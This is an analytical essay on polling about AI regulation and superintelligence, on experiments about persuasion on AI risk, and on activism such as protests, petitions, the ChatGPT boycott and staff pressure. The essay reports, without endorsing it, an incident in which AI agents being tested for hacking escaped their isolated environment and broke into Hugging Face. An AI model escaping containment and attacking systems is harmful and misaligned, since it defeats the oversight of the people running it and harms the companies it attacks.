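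Most people in the CBS poll wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. These two wishes conflict unless China slows down too. Some respondents may have had an international agreement in mind, and others may not have noticed the conflict, since people answering a survey don't have to reconcile their answers. Support for a slowdown may therefore be less secure than the margin of 55% to 13% suggests.

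Forced choices produce larger majorities. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it mattered more for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. Fox News offered voters a similar choice in December 2025, and about eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But hardly anyone favors irresponsible development, so the wording of the Reuters/Ipsos question favors the first option. AP-NORC avoided this problem by having people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten rated human control highly important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Safety ranks first with either method, but the separate ratings also show that a large minority cares a lot about competing with China, which a forced choice can hide.

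Survey questions are more informative when they include a trade-off. A 2025 Gallup survey, sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that campaigns for American technological leadership, found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest development even if it meant fewer rules. The result is especially persuasive because the sponsor might have preferred a different one. However, the question only tested whether people would accept slower progress, and they might answer differently if keeping the rules meant that China would build AGI first.

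### Questions about superintelligence

Few polls ask about superintelligence by name, and most of those that do come from organizations that worry about it. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to new kinds of minds, found in 2023 that 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The same year, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked voters whether regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence. Again, 63% said yes, 16% said no, and 21% did not know.

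The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey from the research firm Bryson Gillette for its 2025 campaign against superintelligence. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), it interviewed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, recruiting them by text message and from a panel. The institute reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% overstates support for a permanent ban because it includes people who would permit superintelligence once it was safe.

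In polls from different years, 63% of respondents would ban superintelligence but only 48% would pause AI development. The timing may explain some of the gap, but there are other good reasons for it. A pause in "AI development" might affect a chatbot that respondents use at work, while superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so banning it would take nothing away from them. People also tend to agree with whatever proposal an interviewer reads out, which raises support for a ban when the question offers no alternative. And because many people have never thought about superintelligence, pollsters have to define it for them, so their answers depend partly on a definition they have just heard.

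These surveys show that most people don't find the idea of prohibition absurd. They are weaker evidence that a majority would keep supporting it through a long campaign. Campaigners may be safer with more ordinary demands, such as the guaranteed "off" switch and the safety tests before release in the AI Policy Institute's recent report. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) puts support for regulation in that report at 82% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans.

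### Trade-offs in seven countries

Ordinary polls let people ask for safety, innovation, national independence and international cooperation all at once. A conjoint experiment makes that harder by having people choose between policies whose features vary at random, so their choices show how much each feature matters to them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

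Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had an objective (protecting people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening innovation), an author (government authorities or technology firms) and a level (national or international). For example, a respondent might have to choose between a safety rule written by technology firms for a single country and an innovation rule written by governments for the whole world. Someone who cared about both safety and public control would have to give up one of them. Before each set of choices, respondents read a short text that gave similar space to the benefits and the risks.

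Safety had the largest effect. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if its objective was safety rather than innovation, so safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in roughly 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so it could not affect the choice. This implies that safety won about 60% of the pairs in which the objectives differed. That is a clear preference, but much smaller than the 73% to 23% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, partly because the pool includes countries where the preference for safety is weak and because the experiment made people weigh other features at the same time.

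The preferences for government over company control, and for international over national rules, were each only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety. They also varied more by country:

| | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
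| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| China | Leans to safety, not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

These results are awkward for campaigners who want an international treaty on advanced AI. Americans and Chinese people would need to accept such a treaty, since their governments would have to restrain most of the leading companies, but they are the two publics that did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two dominant AI powers see more to lose by sharing control, which is plausible, though the experiment did not test it.

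Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky, or its consequences as unpredictable, preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. They conclude that the American approach is badly out of line with public opinion, since the least popular combination was national regulation written by firms to promote innovation. The comparison is fair, but respondents rated even the unpopular options above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. People seem to prefer some kinds of regulation without strongly objecting to the others, so the mismatch may not make many people angry enough to act.

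The paper acknowledges some weaknesses in the experiment. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. About 39% failed an attention check, in which they were supposed to ignore the visible question and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably made the effects look smaller than they are. The Indian sample is a bigger problem because only 5% of it had little education, and to correct for this the researchers gave some respondents the weight of 17 people. By a standard approximation, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 300 randomly chosen people would. The questions were also about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not AGI, so applying the results to decisions about training more powerful models is an extrapolation.

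In a Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025, Americans were among the most concerned about AI, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 50% in the United States, which only Italy matched, and 16% in South Korea.

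### Sponsors, samples and margins of error

Google also pays for a cross-national survey. For the latest edition, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. The previous edition asked people to choose between excitement about AI's possibilities and concern about its risks, and 57% chose excitement. Pew's result looks like the opposite, partly because the two surveys covered different countries and partly because Pew let people say they felt both equally, which was its most common answer. Google could get a positive result without distorting anything, just by leaving out that option.

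Sponsors influence polls most by choosing the questions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, asked voters whether AI would be more helpful or more harmful in the future, and 42% said helpful while 39% said harmful. It also asked whether economic disruption or loss of human control worried them more, and they leaned toward economic disruption. A group campaigning against superintelligence would be unlikely to publish that comparison, and the foundation would be unlikely to ask about a ban on superintelligence. Findings deserve the most trust when sponsors with opposite interests share them. For example, polls by two very different sponsors, Fox News and the AI Policy Institute, both found majorities for caution.

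How pollsters choose their respondents also matters. The ABC and Annenberg polls use probability panels, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. ABC's poll covered 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of the ABC report. Other pollsters use volunteers and weight the answers to match the population. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that its 5,154 respondents were a nonprobability sample. Even a large volunteer sample may differ from the population in ways that weighting misses.

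Volunteer panels are least reliable for rare or extreme answers, because some people click at random to collect a reward. When Pew tested such a panel in 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The Politico poll was also conducted online, and 17% of respondents said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, with identical shares on the left and the right. That could be real agreement, but careless clicking would also produce identical shares, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

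Even a perfect probability sample has a margin of error, and the margin on a change between two polls is larger than the margin on either one. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of Americans in the Annenberg survey who said the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. The later wave, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had 1,320 respondents. At the usual 95% level of confidence, its margin of error on the 68% is

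1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 1,320) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

The 1.67 is the design effect, which accounts for the precision lost through weighting. The earlier wave was about the same size, so its margin is also about 3.3 points. The margin on the difference between the two waves is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. Before rounding, the rise was 2.5 points, so the real change could have been between a fall of about 2 points and a rise of about 7. This result would not have justified a headline saying that demand for regulation was growing. The center reinterviewed 1,241 of the same people, which allows a more precise comparison, but the range from that comparison still just includes no change.

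Question wording affects the results much more than sampling error does. Sampling error could not explain the gap between the 33% who see a high risk of extinction and the 62% who say AI could put humankind's future at risk.

### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but on most questions more Republicans agree with them than disagree. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Most Republicans held this view even though the president, a Republican, calls warnings about AI a hoax. In the Politico poll, people on the left favored a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, and people on the right did so by 44% to 40%.

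This agreement between the parties might not last. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, the shares were about three quarters and about half. The gap was 5 points in the first poll and roughly 25 in the second, though different methods may account for some of that widening. Republicans are also divided over the president's handling of AI. Among those who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approve, compared with 49% of other Republicans. If he made opposition to AI regulation a test of loyalty, some Republicans might change their minds.

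Figures for smaller groups need more caution. The Annenberg Center's press release reports that in the spring, 72% of independents thought the government had done too little, but the center's detailed tables give 61% for the same wave. Only about 160 respondents were independents, so moving a few people between categories can change the result a lot.

Polls differ on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60 about the speed of development, and in the ABC survey 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. In the Fox News poll, however, voters 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the country was taking up AI "too fast". The different questions may explain this, since a student could be comfortable with everyone using chatbots and still dread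 what the companies will build before she looks for a job. Young people's opinions may also be changing, as Gallup (2026) reports that Americans became less positive about AI in 2026, young adults most of all.

Heavy users of AI and non-users differ less over regulation than over AI's likely effects. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users. The survey can't show whether using AI makes people more hopeful or hopeful people use it more. But it weakens Culpepper and Thelen's idea that people who depend on a platform will defend it against regulators, at least while the regulation is hypothetical and hasn't affected the chatbots they use.

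### Experts, elites and the public

AI experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public, but the two groups have similar views on regulation. In surveys that Pew ran in 2024 and published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most of the experts were researchers who had presented at conferences.

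Many AI researchers also take the risk of extinction seriously. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The public rated the risk in words and the researchers gave probabilities, so we can't tell which group is more afraid. But given the researchers' answers, the 33% of Americans who see a high risk of extinction cannot all be dismissed as people influenced by films.

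Lundgren and Tallberg also looked at a different kind of elite, the 1,632 respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. Compared with people who had none of those advantages, the effect of safety on their choices was 8.5 points weaker and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points stronger. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The weaker effect of safety fits the populist view that prosperous people care less about protection from AI, but the stronger effect of government authority does not, because it shows elites were keener to take rule-making away from technology firms.

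These professionals do not control the AI companies, and the public is suspicious of the people who do. In May 2026, 78% of American adults told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, although 71% also said the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances. A campaign aimed at the owners has a large audience, but if it also attacks educated professionals, it may drive away the people who most want governments to write the rules.

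## Whether learning about AI risk changes minds

Campaigners for mass awareness expect people who learn about the risks of AI to become more worried, and worried people to act. Researchers have found some evidence that learning about the risks makes people more worried, but almost none about whether it makes them act.

### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey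 before and after the event.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, if the companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by 6 points, to 57%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could only jump between midpoints.

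| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers raised their estimates most, as campaigners would hope. Estimates among the ten self-described experts fell overall, but only because two of them lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whose views the talk didn't change may have been more likely to say they already knew the subject.

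The result is weak evidence of how such a talk would affect the general public, because people who attend a lecture with that title are already interested. Before it began, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters asked the same question in 2023. There was also no control group, such as people surveyed before and after a lecture on another subject. Some attendees might have changed their answers anyway, and others may have felt that the speaker wanted a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both the self-selection and the social pressure. They did not survey the audience again later, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

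### Randomized experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomized experiments conducted in 2024 with participants from the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

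Experts were harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning and randomly gave each one of four texts. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a magazine article, did not mention AGI. Readers became slightly more concerned, but chance could explain the change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

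Weaker methods produce more dramatic results. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post, describes a pilot in which 79 of 100 people said they were more concerned about AI after about three minutes of reading. But asking people whether a text changed their minds encourages them to say yes. If a random half of a larger group had read the same text, the difference between the halves might have been closer to the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found.

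In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI raised perceived risk the most, but a hopeful one raised support for regulation more, partly because it persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A campaign might therefore need a different tone for each policy it advocates.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Field reports following up with participants, so nobody knows how long these effects lasted. Research on other subjects gives some reason to think they could persist. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion pieces on topics such as transport and taxes. The pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. But those readers did not face a well-funded opposing campaign during that month,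 and an audience for warnings about AI probably would.

### Warnings, jobs and a real incident

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things that resemble their own lives. They also found that online search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the widely reported expert warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers covered a teenager's suicide after his conversations with a chatbot.

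Most of the authors work for organizations that run or advise campaigns, and they recommend a strategy, but their results fit Hoes and Gilardi's. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people thought the immediate harms of AI were more likely than the existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The psychological explanation is less convincing, since people could also ignore warnings of extinction because they find them implausible.

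One test suggests that plausibility matters a great deal. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script as they heard it. In July 2026, the script quoted warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

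In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. When the researchers replaced the executives' warnings in their August script with an account of this incident, participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

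This is suggestive, but the comparison isn't clean. The August groups contained different people, the researchers had also rewritten other parts of the script, and the report gives no figures for the change. Its most useful finding may be that most participants had never heard of the incident. Press coverage of an AI system's attack on a real company had not reached people who would be horrified by it. Campaigners cannot count on an accident to raise awareness, at least if it does not hurt ordinary people.

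### Opinion over time

Americans' concern about AI has not risen steadily as they have heard more about it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, and 50% in June 2025. Nearly all of that rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the share in Pew's surveys went from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Over the next two years, the share who had heard a lot about AI grew from 33% to 47%, but concern barely changed. Much of what people heard in those years came from advertisements, employers and their own use of chatbots, so hearing about AI does not necessarily mean hearing about its risks.

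More recent polls show opinion of AI worsening again. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. This 11-point rise is probably real, since the margin of error on the change is less than 5 points if the two polls were about equally precise. The share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. The simplest explanation is that many undecided people turned against AI, along with a smaller number of supporters. Rutgers also found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024.

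Fear of losing control of AI has no such clear trend. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, another forum post, claims that this fear fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, wrote in 2025 that it was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. The lower figure most likely comes from a differently worded question.

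### What could explain the rise

Fear for jobs grew even faster than the general pessimism. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the same year. But comparing generations suggests that job fears don't explain the pessimism well. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than baby boomers to expect fewer jobs (81% against 66%), but slightly less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their own lives (55% against 58%). And only 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, although that was up from 21%.

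Worry about electricity bills is another possible explanation. Nearly two thirds of adults opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% of those opponents, or almost half of all adults, gave electricity costs as a reason. But they chose it from a list of three reasons, and Quinnipiac did not report a figure for 2025, so the poll can't show whether this worry had grown or had affected opinions about AI in general.

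Books and films probably played a small direct part. Eleven percent of American adults is nearly 30 million people, many times the readership of a successful book about AI, though a book can also reach people who haven't read it through interviews and news coverage. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the risks, opened in cinemas at the end of March, after Quinnipiac University had finished its interviews.

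The hacking incident cannot explain the rise, because it happened four months after the poll. It is unclear whether it has changed national opinion since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its summer wave on July 19, before most people could have learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But almost the same share of respondents said AI was moving too fast in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's October poll, and the difference should have been larger if the incident had transformed public opinion.

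### Knowledge, use and support for regulation

People who say they know more about AI are both more hopeful and more worried. In the Quinnipiac poll, 40% of those who said they knew a great deal expected more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 22% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Yet 50% of the first group were very concerned about AI, against 31% of the second. The poll also asked whether the people leading AI development represented the respondent's interests:

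| Self-rated knowledge of AI | They do | They do not | Don't know enough to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 9% | 64% | 27% |
| A good amount | 7% | 55% | 36% |
| Just some | 3% | 43% | 50% |
| Hardly anything | 1% | 29% | 69% |

This is encouraging for the awakening argument. People who don't follow AI are mostly undecided about the companies, and hardly any support them. If they learned more and came to think like the people who already know more, most would object.

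Frequent users of AI also want it regulated, though they view it more favorably than other people do, according to a Johns Hopkins survey and the Annenberg Center's polls. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Support for regulation also seems to rise with knowledge. In the Quinnipiac poll, college graduates were more likely than other adults to say they knew at least a good amount about AI (55% to 39%), and more likely to say the government was not doing enough to regulate it (80% to 71%). But education is correlated with party and income, so knowledge may not be the cause.

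These surveys also can't show whether learning about AI risk makes people worried or worried people learn more about it. Field found that 15% of experts who were familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved. Among the other experts, 41% thought so. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it.

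*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzes a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers depend on one another. People who sought out information about AI were more likely to have heard of the EU's planned rules, but support for legal requirements depended more on politics and on whether people thought those rules were adequate. The model allowed information to affect attitudes but not the reverse, so it could not detect whether worried people were seeking out news about AI.

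Trust in government also affects whether concern about AI becomes support for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of an American survey, found that support for slowing or banning AI was more likely both among people who saw more risk in it and among people who trusted the government more. Low trust can be an obstacle, as the Engagious groups show. Conservatives who had come to accept the risks still disliked the idea of "more regulation", although they supported specific measures such as a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules. But participants supported the specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

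### From concern to action

None of these experiments shows that learning about AI risk leads people to act. Field and the Harvard survey measured only opinions. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives no result for it.

Changes in opinion may be a poor guide to whether people will act. In two experiments with nearly 18,000 people, chatbots tried to win support for various petitions. A conversation's effect on people's opinion of a petition did not predict how much it increased the number who signed. A message that changes survey answers could therefore be the wrong one for getting people to attend a public meeting.

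Measuring action is difficult mainly because so few people act. Suppose 1% of adults would contact their representative about AI in a given month anyway, and a leaflet raises this to 1.5%. The leaflet would be very successful, increasing the number of people who make contact by half. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 7,700 people who received the leaflet and 7,700 who did not. A large campaign could run this test during its ordinary mailings by leaving out some households at random and asking both groups a month later whether they had contacted their representative.

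## Protests, petitions, boycotts and staff pressure

People who object to how companies are building AGI have marched, signed letters, cancelled subscriptions and, in a few cases, gone on hunger strike. Marches and petitions work mainly through publicity, while boycotts can reduce a company's revenue and walkouts can deprive it of skilled labor. Some of what campaigners wanted happened soon after they acted. But in 2026 the companies were also responding to security breaches, government restrictions and warnings from their own researchers, so the timing alone does not show that the pressure worked.

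### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful models until developers can make them safe. On February 28, 2026, its British branch and other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, demanding that chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports a peak of about 300 and an organizers' estimate of 500, compared with a few dozen at a protest the previous summer.

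Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began with a narrower demand, that each chief executive promise to pause if every other major company credibly did the same. Nearly 200 people marched for this in San Francisco in March, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Attendance estimates for a second march, on July 11, range from over 200 in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* to about 400 in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026).

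A conditional promise to pause addresses the usual objection that a company that pauses alone only hands the lead to a rival. It would also require nothing of a chief executive until all the others agreed. But Financial Express reports that no company had directly responded to the demand. The group's website cites a January interview, two months before its first march, in which Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when a journalist asked about a collective pause. Trazzi's 2025 hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office may have prompted the question, but there is no evidence that it changed Hassabis's mind. Another hunger striker, Guido Reichstadter, spent 30 days outside Anthropic, and the company did not pause.

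StopAI, a San Francisco group, wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Its biggest success has been publicity. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender's office, which was representing some of the protesters, walked on stage during a public interview to hand Sam Altman a subpoena.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Unions have members, staff and money, which the groups founded by people worried that AI could cause human extinction mostly lack. On October 20, Irreplaceable organized walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses, calling for a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. But only about two dozen people came to the San Francisco rally, where signs included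 "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

PauseAI UK hopes its protests will grow exponentially. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a forum post about the group's work, describes a scenario in which they double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister has to respond. One commenter was skeptical about the timing. Starting from 300 people, reaching a million would take almost 12 doublings, or until the end of 2032, and many of the marchers expect superintelligence before then.

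The evidence of growth is mixed. Hundreds marched in London again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The Russian state news agency TASS counted about 1,000 people outside Downing Street, Подмосковье сегодня reports. That is more than the roughly 700 the group's scenario required by then, but a single count by a state agency is weak evidence. In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race drew about 150 people on November 14, fewer than in March, although it held rallies in some 20 other cities that day, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. By then it was asking Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

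The San Francisco figures also suggest that the Hugging Face attack did not draw people to protest. The July march took place before anyone outside the companies knew about the attack. About two dozen people came to a rally on September 17, two months after the attack became public (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Protests have not frightened investors either. In November, demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic to demand a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The company had just gone public, and Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that investors were captivated.

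### Petitions and work with legislators

The political economist Susanne Lohmann explained in 1993 why legislators might learn more from some protests than others. Protesting takes time and effort, so those who do it show that they care. But a sensible legislator discounts activists who would have turned up anyway and pays attention when unexpected people join them. By this logic, a legislator learns very little from a stranger's online signature, because signing takes seconds.

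Petitions about AI have drawn many signatures but won few concessions. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no major company did. More than 800 experts and public figures initially signed the institute's statement on superintelligence, published on October 22, 2025, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at over 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. No country has enacted the prohibition the statement called for. The statement may still have helped indirectly. Stop the AI Race moved from asking for promises to asking for a ban on superintelligence, though the group could have done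 so without the statement.

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, relies less on large numbers of supporters. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and ask them to support a public statement, and its website helps constituents write to their representatives. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI UK used a similar method to get 63 British politicians to sign an open letter, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public promise about safety testing when it released a new model.

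The campaigns fairly clearly caused these signatures, because few of the politicians would have written such a statement unprompted. Their effect on the law is much less clear. The governing Labour Party had already promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government had not introduced a bill when ControlAI passed 100 supporters. The campaign has gained a list of politicians who would have to explain themselves if they voted against such a bill.

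### The ChatGPT boycott

When QuitGPT began in early 2026, its first complaints had little to do with AGI. It objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of OpenAI's technology to screen résumés (Geo News, 2026).

At the end of February the campaign took up a bigger cause, OpenAI's agreement to a military contract. Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026) quotes QuitGPT's claim that OpenAI had allowed "any lawful purpose", including killer robots.

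Americans quickly began uninstalling the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate and downloaded it 13% less, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026). It is hard to tell from these figures how many people left, because the usual number of uninstalls might be small. QuitGPT's own totals are even harder to interpret. Its figure of 2.5 million in early March combined people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had left, they would have been fewer than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

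Paying customers matter much more than their share of users suggests. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026), the campaign claimed on its website in February that over 700,000 people had pledged to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions, but nobody had independently verified the figure. If all of them had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million, compared with the $200 million its Pentagon contract was worth. A boycott of that size could therefore have made a single contract not worth signing, although it would not have threatened the company. Free users have less leverage because, as a commenter on the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out, OpenAI saves computing costs when they leave.

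In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organizers of QuitGPT claim 4.5 million supporters and say that public pressure led Altman to admit to his staff that he had handled the deal badly. But employees and the press were also criticizing him, and many users may have left because of the news without ever hearing of QuitGPT. Altman could also regret how he handled the deal without giving it up. Research on other boycotts suggests that publicity matters more than lost sales. Brayden King (2008), who studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of media attention.

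During the ChatGPT boycott, many users moved to Anthropic, whose Claude app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). These users rewarded a company for setting limits on military use, which may encourage others to do the same. But they also gave money and customers to another company that is trying to build AGI, an awkward result for people who want to slow AGI down.

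### Staff pressure

Employees have won some clear concessions from technology companies. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In May 2024, after Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares unless they agreed never to criticize it, the company released former employees from those agreements. Both companies acted soon after employees or journalists made the dispute public. But Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, so concessions to staff may not last unless the law backs them up.

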